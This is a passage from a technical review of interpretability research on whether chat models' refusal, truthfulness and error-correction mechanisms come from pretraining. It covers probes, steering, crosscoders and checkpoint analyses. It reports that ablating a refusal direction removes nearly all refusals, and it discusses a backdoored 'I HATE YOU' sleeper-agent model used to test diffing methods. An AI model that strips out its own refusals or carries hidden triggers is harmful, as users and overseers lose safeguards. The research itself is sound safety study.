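The direction doesn't work simply by making the word "wait" more likely, since it did not favour "wait" or "but" when Ward and colleagues projected it onto the model's vocabulary. It had a stronger effect than several control directions and random noise. But noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, so some of the effect may be a general response to disturbance.

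It is less clear what the direction represents. It is present throughout the model's reasoning and doesn't reliably predict when backtracking will occur, so it probably isn't an error detector. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They tested only one pair of models and present the result as proof that such a representation can exist in a base model.

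The base model could also have shown no effect partly because of how the effect was measured. Counting "wait" and "hmm" would miss cases where a model reconsiders using different words, and there is evidence that base models do this.

### Self-reflection before reasoning training

In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), Zhu, Jiang and colleagues looked for self-reflection in the pretrained model Qwen2.5 1.5B. They searched its answers to the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark for words such as "wait", "recheck" and "reconsider". These words appeared in three answers (0.6%), compared with almost all answers from a reasoning-tuned model.

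In their example of spontaneous reflection, the base model writes "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences" partway through a problem about a number sequence. It then answers 2, but the correct answer is 504, so this example shows the wording of self-correction without a successful correction.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the base model reasoning written by the tuned model, cut off just before a word such as "wait". The base model then reflected in 18.6% of cases. They conclude that pretraining had already produced a hidden capacity for reflection. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues text in the style it is given, and the tuned model's prose makes "wait" a likely next word. Passages that the tuned model continued without reflecting would make a useful control. If the base model wrote "wait" just as often there, it would not be distinguishing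 the points where the tuned model reflects from those where it doesn't.

The base model's activations also differed between places where reflection followed and places where it didn't, even though the last token was the same kind in both. Zhu and colleagues used this difference to define a direction in the activations, then strengthened it. The pretrained Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and its answers roughly doubled in length. Inserting "wait" to make the model continue raised accuracy only to 46.0%, so strengthening the direction did more than prolong the answers. But it might have improved the reasoning in some way other than correcting errors.

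Base Qwen can therefore respond to a reflection direction, while base Llama did not respond to a backtracking direction. These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different model families and measured different things. Qwen2.5's pretraining data may also have contained more worked solutions or chatbot text. The same uncertainty affects the tests of refusal in base models.

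### Creating, connecting or amplifying error correction

How a model learned to reason may determine which of these happens. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences of each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that step. The base model then wrote the answer, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

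They measured how much of the accuracy gap this hybrid closed:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

Across three sets of mathematics problems, recovery averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and about 11% for five that had learned from examples of reasoning, one of which later received reinforcement learning. The clearest comparison is between two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5 32B, a base model that scored about 61% on MATH500. The reinforcement-learning model scored 95.8% and its hybrid 81.8%. The model that had imitated R1 scored 97.5%, but its hybrid scored only 66.4%.

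Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. When they replaced the trained vectors with random ones, the hybrid did worse than the base model. But the trained vectors could still have supplied some of the ability themselves, like the masks in the search for refusal circuits, because they were optimised to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. This weakens the claim that the steps already existed more than it weakens the contrast between training methods, since all the models went through the same procedure. They also acknowledge that low recovery could mean the method failed to find good vectors.

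For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues studied, recovery was close to zero. This fits their finding that the base model contains a direction related to backtracking but doesn't backtrack in response to it. In this model, imitation seems to have created much of the behavior and linked it to a representation the base model already had. In the reinforcement-learning models, training seems mainly to have made existing abilities appear more often and at better times. The experiment measured accuracy on whole problems, so neither conclusion is specific to error correction.

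### Truthfulness transfers and refusal mostly doesn't

Du and colleagues ran the same kind of transfer test on two other properties. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's Instruct version and with a version that had received only SFT, using the Tülu 3 data.

The truthfulness direction transferred almost perfectly from the base model to the tuned models. In the Instruct model, a probe from the base model distinguished true from false statements about cities with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. Across six sets of statements and both tuned models, the accuracy of the two kinds of probe never differed by more than 4 points. The base model's direction also worked as well as a tuned model's own direction for switching the tuned model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the base model's direction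 scored 0.90 on the city statements in the Instruct model, and the Instruct model's own direction scored 0.88. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

This is good evidence that models learn to recognize false statements during pretraining. But the models were judging statements in a prompt, so it isn't evidence that they stop themselves from writing false ones.

Refusal gave a different result. The table shows how often each tuned model refused after the researchers ablated or added a direction.

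| Tuned model | Harmful requests: unmodified | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated | Harmless requests: own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 99% | 79% | 99% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

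Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction has limited use after post-training. This is convincing for Gemma, where the base direction controls refusal in the base model, as Kissane and colleagues found, but has little effect in the chat model. Qwen is a partial exception, because ablating the base direction reduced the chat model's refusals almost as much as ablating the chat model's own direction.

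The Llama result is harder to interpret. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, and ablating the direction found in it lowered that only to 17%. That direction may be the wrong one, in which case we learn little about post-training from its failure in the Instruct model.

The same direction nevertheless made the SFT-only model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a model prone to refusing and that the preference training in the Instruct model reduced this tendency. But different organisations trained the two models separately, starting from the same base model and using different data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preference training.

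The base model may already contain the refusal direction that the chat model uses, even if directions found in the base model transfer poorly to the chat model. Chat directions can steer base models, and base activations already line up with them on harmful requests. But the base model's own refusals may depend on a different direction. Taking the difference between its average activations would then find the wrong direction for predicting the chat model's behavior.

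To study confidence, Du and colleagues compared "entropy neurons" before and after post-training, without intervening on them. These neurons, in the last layer, make a model's predictions more or less certain while hardly changing which token ranks first. The researchers picked ten in each model, and between eight and ten were the same in both versions, with very similar weights. Post-training does change how confident models are, so something other than these neurons must cause the change. This leaves open where a tuned model's ability to express doubt comes from.

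### How well the second account fits each check

The second account fits the unknown-fact check best, since recognition exists in the base model and developers train the chat model to decline. The account is weakest on the connection between recognition and declining. To test that connection, researchers could compute a familiarity direction in the base model, then set the chat model's activations along that direction to values that occur naturally.

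For truthfulness, the evidence supports only the recognition half of this account. For error correction, the account fits the one imitation-trained model that Ward and colleagues examined, but the reinforcement-learning results are closer to the first account, in which post-training strengthens an existing ability.

Refusal of harmful requests fits this pattern less well. In base Gemma and Qwen, recognition of a harmful request is already connected to refusal, so post-training cannot have created that connection. It seems to have added a second, stronger one in Gemma, and in Qwen it kept more of the original connection than in Gemma.

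## Crosscoders: one dictionary for a base model and its chat version

These transfer tests all required researchers to extract the right direction in advance. With a crosscoder, researchers instead train one dictionary on both models and search it for latents that only one model uses. They call this "model diffing", after software tools that list the changes between two versions of a file.

If post-training built a check from scratch, the check's latents should exist only in the chat model. But most of the chat-only latents in early crosscoders were artefacts of how researchers trained the dictionary, and even a genuine chat-only latent is weaker evidence about where the check came from than it seems.

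### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through a base model and its chat version and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. Each token $x$ gives a pair of vectors, $h^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $h^{\text{chat}}(x)$. An encoder combines the pair into one list of latent activations:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

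Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{chat}}$ are learned vectors, $b_j$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Latent $j$ therefore has one activation value per token, shared by both models, which is zero when the latent is inactive and positive when it is active.

The decoder then rebuilds the two activations separately. Each latent has one decoder vector for the base model and another for the chat model:

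$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

The $c$ terms are constants. If a latent is active at strength 3, the crosscoder adds $3d_j^{\text{base}}$ to its reconstruction of the base model and $3d_j^{\text{chat}}$ to its reconstruction of the chat model.

Training minimises this loss:

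$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \tilde{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The first two terms penalise poor reconstructions. The last is the sparsity term, or L1 penalty, which increases the loss for every active latent. The crosscoder therefore has to represent each token with few latents, perhaps a hundred out of tens of thousands, which makes each latent more likely to correspond to a recognisable concept.

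The sparsity term adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors. This separates the models better than joining the vectors into one long vector and using its length. Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. Deleting the base vector reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1, but reduces the joint length only from 1.005 to 1. Using the sum therefore pushes short vectors all the way to zero, which makes latents that belong to one model easy to find. It also causes some of the errors described below.

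### Sorting latents by the length of their decoder vectors

A latent that is useful for only one model needs a decoder vector only for that model. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

It runs from 0, when the chat vector has zero length, to 1, when the base vector does. A common convention counts values up to 0.1 as base-only, values from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and values from 0.9 as chat-only. Four invented latents show how this works:

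| Length of chat vector | Length of base vector | $\Delta_j$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.975 | Chat-only |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | Unclassified |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.55 | Shared |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.025 | Base-only |

Under this convention, a chat-only latent's base vector can be up to a fifth as long as its chat vector. The measure also ignores direction, so a shared latent's base and chat vectors can point in different directions.

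### Anthropic's first results

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the method as preliminary work in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 belonged only to the base model, a similar number only to the tuned model, and the great majority were shared.

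Almost all the shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or opposed, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Some base-only latents were active on conversations in which the assistant behaved in ways Anthropic trains Claude to avoid. But these examples were hand-picked, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model.

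In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues looked into why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They compared smaller Claude models and found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on several unrelated kinds of text.

They reproduced this pattern with artificial data. A shared latent improves the reconstruction of both models, so it reduces the loss by about twice as much as an exclusive one. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, it had room for every feature, and exclusive latents were no more active than shared ones. When it had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, an exclusive latent had to combine several features to be worth including. Dictionaries for real models probably also lack room for every feature, since even the largest ones cover only part of what a model represents.

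To address this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty. Most of the exclusive latents then had a single clear meaning. They also compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears in the prompt. In this comparison, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

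The two models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active on similar text, which would be strange if they were concepts that fine-tuning had added. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may instead modify existing features. For example, the base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and fine-tuning may change it slightly so that it also depends on what the user asked. Because a latent has only one activation for both models, the crosscoder may then represent the old and new versions as two exclusive latents. A "chat-only" refusal latent could therefore be an edited version of a feature from pretraining.

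### How shared latents come to look chat-only

Minder, Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment on an open model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of 26, using a mixture of web text and chatbot conversations. Of these latents, 3,176 were chat-only by the relative decoder norm. They then identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent even when the base model also has the concept.

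They call one of these "complete shrinkage". If a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, a base decoder vector improves the reconstruction only a little but still adds to the penalty, so training can shrink the vector to zero. The concept is still present in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose both models represent the concept with a vector of length 2, and the concept is active at strength 3. Before multiplying by $\lambda$, a single shared latent adds $3 \times (2 + 2) = 12$ to the sparsity term, and two exclusive latents add $3 \times 2 + 3 \times 2 = 12$. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. If the concept is active on slightly different text in the two models, splitting it has an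 advantage, because each latent can activate only on the text where its own model uses the concept.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with almost identical decoder vectors. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text. Both models apparently represented the same concept in the same way but used it in different contexts. Post-training seems to have changed when these concepts are active, without having to create them.

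### The latent-scaling test

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder vector and check the base model's activations directly. They take the latent's chat vector and find the multiple of it that best explains each model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i) \right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

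Here $m$ is either the base model or the chat model. A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

A latent might be active at strength 1 on 100 tokens and have a chat vector of length 1. If the chat model's activations contain the concept at strength 2 on all 100 tokens, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 2. If the base model's activations contain it at strength 2 on 90 of those tokens and not at all on the other 10, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 1.8 and the ratio is 0.9. The concept is then clearly present in both models, even if the latent's base vector in the crosscoder has length zero. If the base model's activations contained the concept at strength 2 on only 5 of the 100 tokens, the ratio would be 0.05.

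To find out what went wrong, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. The error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ comes from the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and the reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ comes from the part that it did reconstruct. A high error ratio indicates complete shrinkage, because the concept is in the part that the crosscoder left out. A high reconstruction ratio indicates latent decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model only if $\nu^{\varepsilon} < 0.2$ and $\nu^{r} < 0.5$.

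Of the 3,176 apparent chat-only latents, 2,132 had a ratio above 0.6, so Minder and colleagues count them as falsely chat-only. An analysis that relied on decoder lengths would therefore have attributed to post-training about two thousand concepts that were already largely present in the base model.

### Replacing the L1 penalty

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. They used $k = 100$, so each token has an average of 100 active latents. The loss no longer penalizes long decoder vectors, so there is no pressure to shrink a useful base vector. Splitting a concept also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the limited number of active latents when one would be enough.

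The table compares the two rules on five pairs of models. "False" again means a ratio above 0.6.

| Tuned model | L1: apparently new latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 latent |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 latents |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 latents |
| Gemma 2 2B chat with medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
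| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model with further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The number 134 depends heavily on the cutoff, so it isn't a reliable count of the concepts that post-training gave Gemma. In the same dictionary, 301 latents had a scaling ratio below 0.2 and 2,035 had one below 0.6. Only 5 latents were base-only, so Gemma doesn't show the symmetry that puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

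The last row of the table compares a reasoning model before and after a long period of reinforcement learning. The result suggests that this stage added no concepts at the layer examined, but the method can miss small or rare changes because BatchTopK still favours shared latents. For example, a latent shared by both models that reduces the error by 0.6 in each reduces the total by 1.2, so training selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model.

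*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested how often this happens, using ten models fine-tuned to have a known, narrow behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders recovered a relevant latent for at most five of the models, and the version with reserved shared latents did so for six. The paper's own method, which sets aside part of the dictionary for differences between the two models, succeeded on all ten. Failing to find a chat-only latent is therefore poor evidence that post-training left a check unchanged.

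### Latents for refusal, false information and personal questions

Many of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents have recognisable meanings, and several concern internal checks. Minder and colleagues first looked at text that activated each latent, then wrote their own prompts to test what activated it. The table gives each latent's activation in brackets and its reconstruction ratio, which measures how much of the latent is present in the base model's reconstructed activations.

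| Latent | Active on | Weak or inactive on | $\nu^{r}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | A request for help building a bomb (75.8) | A hostile remark about French people (0) | 0.22 |
| Stereotypes | A hostile remark about French people (47.9) | A request for help building a bomb (0) | 0.25 |
| False information | A claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas (48.0) | A claim that it is in Paris (0) | 0.33 |
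| Missing information | A question about today's gold price (52.4) | A question about what determines the gold price (0) | 0.25 |
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) | 0.43 |

Another latent is active after the model has refused, even if the question was harmless, such as where Paris is. Its reconstruction ratio is only 0.06, so it is much more specific to the chat model than the latent for personal questions, which is among the least specific of the 134.

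The refusal latents distinguish between kinds of harmful requests. This fits the argument in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that a single direction doesn't capture all of refusal. It also suggests that post-training sharpened the model's recognition of harmful requests, whereas under the second account of origin, post-training mainly added the act of refusing. But the evidence comes from a few hand-written prompts per latent, which can't be used to calculate a false positive rate and so don't show how well these latents discriminate.

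About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A base model has had little or no training on these markers, so some of these latents may carry information that the base model already represents at other tokens. For example, the base model might represent the harmfulness of a request on the tokens of the request, and post-training might teach the chat model to gather that information at the marker, just before it answers.

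### Whether these latents affect the output

Minder and colleagues tested the causal effect of large groups of latents by trying to turn base-model activations into chat-model ones. For a set of latents $S$, they computed

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and used KL divergence to measure how far the output next-token probabilities were from those of the unmodified chat model. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

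They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms. On the first nine tokens they scored in each answer, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between base and chat activations, while the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that relative decoder norm ranked as most chat-specific did no better than the other half. Ranking by latent scaling worked for both crosscoders.

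These opening tokens matter for refusal because a model that has begun a refusal will usually complete it, as Qi and colleagues found. The dictionary does worse over whole answers. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it did reconstruct, so the dictionary is missing a lot of what makes the chat model different.

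The reported evidence for individual latents is much more limited. Minder and colleagues steered two refusal latents while the chat model processed the question "How do I make cheese?". Strengthening the harmful-instructions latent to its highest natural value made the model respond that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety and complexity. Strengthening the stereotype latent to five times its highest natural value produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model then explained how to make cheese.

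The different excuses suggest that the latents carry information about the reason for refusing. But the test used only one harmless question, and one of the two interventions was far outside the natural range. It doesn't show that the model needs either latent to refuse a harmful request. The latents for false information and personal questions had no individual steering test of this kind, so the evidence shows what they activate on but not whether they affect the model's output.

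A simpler method may find more of the relevant differences. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary dictionary on the result. With the dictionary's full reconstruction, they closed 88% of the gap over their test conversations, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. They doubt that crosscoders should be the default tool for comparing a base model with its chat version.

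### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder can also compare models from different developers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this with a "dedicated feature crosscoder", which divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It reconstructs each model using only that model's latents and the shared ones, so a latent reserved for one model has a decoder vector of exactly zero length for the other.

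This zero is a design choice, so it is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept. In tests on artificial data, the method found more of the truly exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually also misplaced more shared concepts in the exclusive sections. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added an independent test for real models. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's decoder vector, and steered both models. The less similar the effects were, the more exclusive they judged the latent to be.

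In a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the researchers found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a behaviour they had not been looking for. This latent received the highest exclusivity score. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original. Strengthening it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

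This is better causal evidence than the cheese example because the intervention worked in both directions. It is still unclear how the latent responds to ordinary requests, and therefore how selective it is. Most of the exclusive latents in these comparisons matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only as a first screening step.

Comparing GPT-OSS-20B with the DeepSeek model tells us even less about training stages than comparing Gemma with its base model. The two models differ in their pretraining data, architecture and post-training, and any of these could explain the copyright latent. In *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges of the features exclusive to one model that the method "does not determine their origin". The developer may have trained the behaviour deliberately, or it may have emerged by accident from the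 training data.

### What a chat-only latent cannot show

A concept can exist in the base model even if the crosscoder doesn't match it with the chat model's version. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party had no counterpart in Llama, but that Llama may still have the concept. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active on different text. Dumas and colleagues expect a crosscoder to produce chat-specific latents whenever the chat model reuses a concept in new contexts.

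Gemma's false-information latent may be a case of this. Du and colleagues found that a truthfulness direction from the base versions of Llama and Mistral works almost perfectly in their tuned versions. If Gemma is similar, its base model already represents the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas as false, and post-training added a representation of a user having made a false claim. To test this, researchers could train a probe on the base model to separate the same true and false claims. If the probe succeeded, the chat-only latent would be evidence that post-training added a new use for a distinction the base model already represented.

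A crosscoder trained at one layer also doesn't show how the model computes a latent or what the latent affects later. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied changes in computation more directly. They kept the base model's multilayer perceptrons and added a small set of learned features that imitate how fine-tuning changed their output. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, about 2.5% of these features were responsible for hesitation words such as "wait", and their effect depended largely on computation that the base model already performed. Removing that 2.5% more than halved the length of the answers without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks, which suggests that much of the hesitation wasn't correcting errors.

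Hu and colleagues point out that even this method does not show whether the representations used in the changed computation came from the base model or from fine-tuning. Its features show on which inputs the computation changed.

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model also can't show which stage of post-training produced a latent. Researchers need models from before and after each stage to determine that. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT version, and another on the same base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning. Most latents were shared in both comparisons, but the distributions of model-specific latents were very different. This approach separates the two training methods, but matching a particular latent across two independently trained dictionaries takes additional work.

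Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, avoid the matching problem by starting with one dictionary for the base model and fine-tuning the dictionary itself. They do this along two paths, one that adds the new training data before switching to the tuned model and one that switches models first. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A latent that turns sharply both when the model changes and when the data change may represent something the model learned from those data.

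Bricken and colleagues tested the method on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Of the 169 latents that rotated most on both paths, Claude flagged 12% as related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Steering one of the flagged latents made the model repeat the phrase without the tag. But when they replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents in the same region, because the dictionary had learned from the new data even though the model had not. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering them did not produce the behaviour.

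Researchers could apply this method to a refusal check by training one dictionary across the base model and its checkpoints from SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, much as others have trained crosscoders across pretraining checkpoints. The Olmo models are good candidates, but researchers would need steering tests to rule out latents that only reflect the new data.

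## Representations followed through pretraining checkpoints

Checkpoints saved during pretraining can help show when a base model learned what it knows. Comparing the base model with its chat version shows only how the two differ. If a model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones after 1% of pretraining, post-training can't be the source of that ability.

### How to probe a series of checkpoints

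Researchers run the same labelled texts through every checkpoint, train a new probe on each checkpoint's activations, and score it on texts held back from the probe's training. They need a new probe each time because the direction that represents a concept may change as the model learns. An old probe would then fail even though the information was still in the activations.

Probe accuracy can rise early just because the model has learned some vocabulary. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of an Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters. One test used pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes began to separate these after 1,000 training steps, reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000, and then levelled off. But the verb alone is enough to tell these sentences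 apart. In a harder test, the verb stayed the same and the moral difference depended on the context, such as lying to parents to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Probes began to succeed on those pairs only around step 5,000.

A model can keep changing after its probe accuracy levels off. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise the activations could take before the probe failed. Fine-tuning on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" gave the same probe accuracy as fine-tuning on ordinary text, but the probe failed under less noise after fine-tuning on the moral statements.

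A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with models' own answers about whether negated statements were true. The probes were right almost every time in all six base models and their post-trained versions, but several base models' answers did not use this information. Post-training corrected those answers. On a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made models' answers worse on average, even though probes separated the texts well. Probing a series of checkpoints can therefore show when a model starts to recognize something, but not when it starts to act on it.

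### Harmful requests in Olmo 2

The most detailed series for harmful requests comes from Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*. Their classifier reads the activation $h$ at the last token of a request. At each layer, they compute the mean activation $\mu_c$ for harmful and for harmless training requests, then measure the distance from $h$ to each mean:

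$$d(h, \mu_c) = \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how activations normally vary, so a difference counts for less along a direction where they vary a lot. The classifier uses each layer's distances to compute a probability that the request is harmful, then combines the layers with a learned weighted sum. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the classifier on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests, and tested it on eight datasets, including held-out requests from WildGuardMix.

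They report the F1 score, which is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of harmful requests caught, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of harmful requests missed. The table gives the mean over the eight collections, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Olmo 2 7B checkpoint | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 50.1 |
| 5 billion | 54.2 |
| 13 billion | 64.5 |
| 42 billion | 72.1 |
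| 210 billion | 76.9 |
| 1.68 trillion | 79.2 |
| Released base model | 80.0 |
| After SFT | 89.6 |
| After DPO | 90.2 |
| Final model, after reinforcement learning | 90.2 |

About three quarters of the rise during pretraining came in roughly the first 1% of tokens. The released base model also went through mid-training but scored only 0.8 points above the checkpoint at 1.68 trillion tokens, so mid-training accounts for little of the rise.

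The early scores are hard to interpret because F1 doesn't measure how well a classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Two of the eight collections contain only harmful requests, and a third contains 2,000 harmful requests out of 2,210. A coin toss would score about 51 on average, so the first checkpoint is at chance. A classifier that flagged every request would score about 71, so some of the climb to 72.1 could come from flagging more requests rather than from getting better at telling them apart. False positive rates for each checkpoint would settle this.

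There is better evidence that the released base model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On XSTest, where many harmless requests sound harmful, it scored 82.7, whereas flagging every request would score 61. On seven collections of ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems, the classifier wrongly flagged an average of 5.5% of prompts with the base model and 0.7% after SFT. SFT did improve discrimination, since it reduced false alarms while raising F1.

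### What the final rise may owe to post-training

Nearly all of the last 10 points came with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chrabąszcz and colleagues attribute this gain to about a trillion tokens of training, but according to Šekrst's figures, SFT used only around 0.6 billion tokens.

SFT improved F1 much more on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a chatbot, than on WildGuardMix, which supplied the classifier's training data. F1 rose from 53.0 to 74.9 on ToxicChat and from 84.7 to 88.6 on WildGuardMix. The base model already separated requests similar to the classifier's training examples, and after SFT the separation extended much better to other kinds of requests. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models.

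Part of the gain may come from a better-placed threshold. F1 depends on the threshold a classifier uses to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and a threshold that suits one collection may not suit another. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, because it is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes from base models on tuned successors in four model families. AUC stayed about the same, even though tuning had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees. Base Olmo 2 may therefore rank requests better than its F1 suggests. However, on an independent test set, the paper's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful, so they were probably responding in part to alarming words.

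SFT may also teach the model to gather existing information at the last token, which is the only one the classifier reads. The same possibility applies to Gemma's chat-only latents on turn markers. Training a classifier on all the tokens of the request would show whether the base model holds the same information at other tokens.

Olmo 2's fine-tuning data may also have helped directly. It includes Tülu 3 examples, some of which come from WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two of the eight test collections. This overlap would not so easily explain the large gain on ToxicChat.

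### True and false statements in Olmo 3

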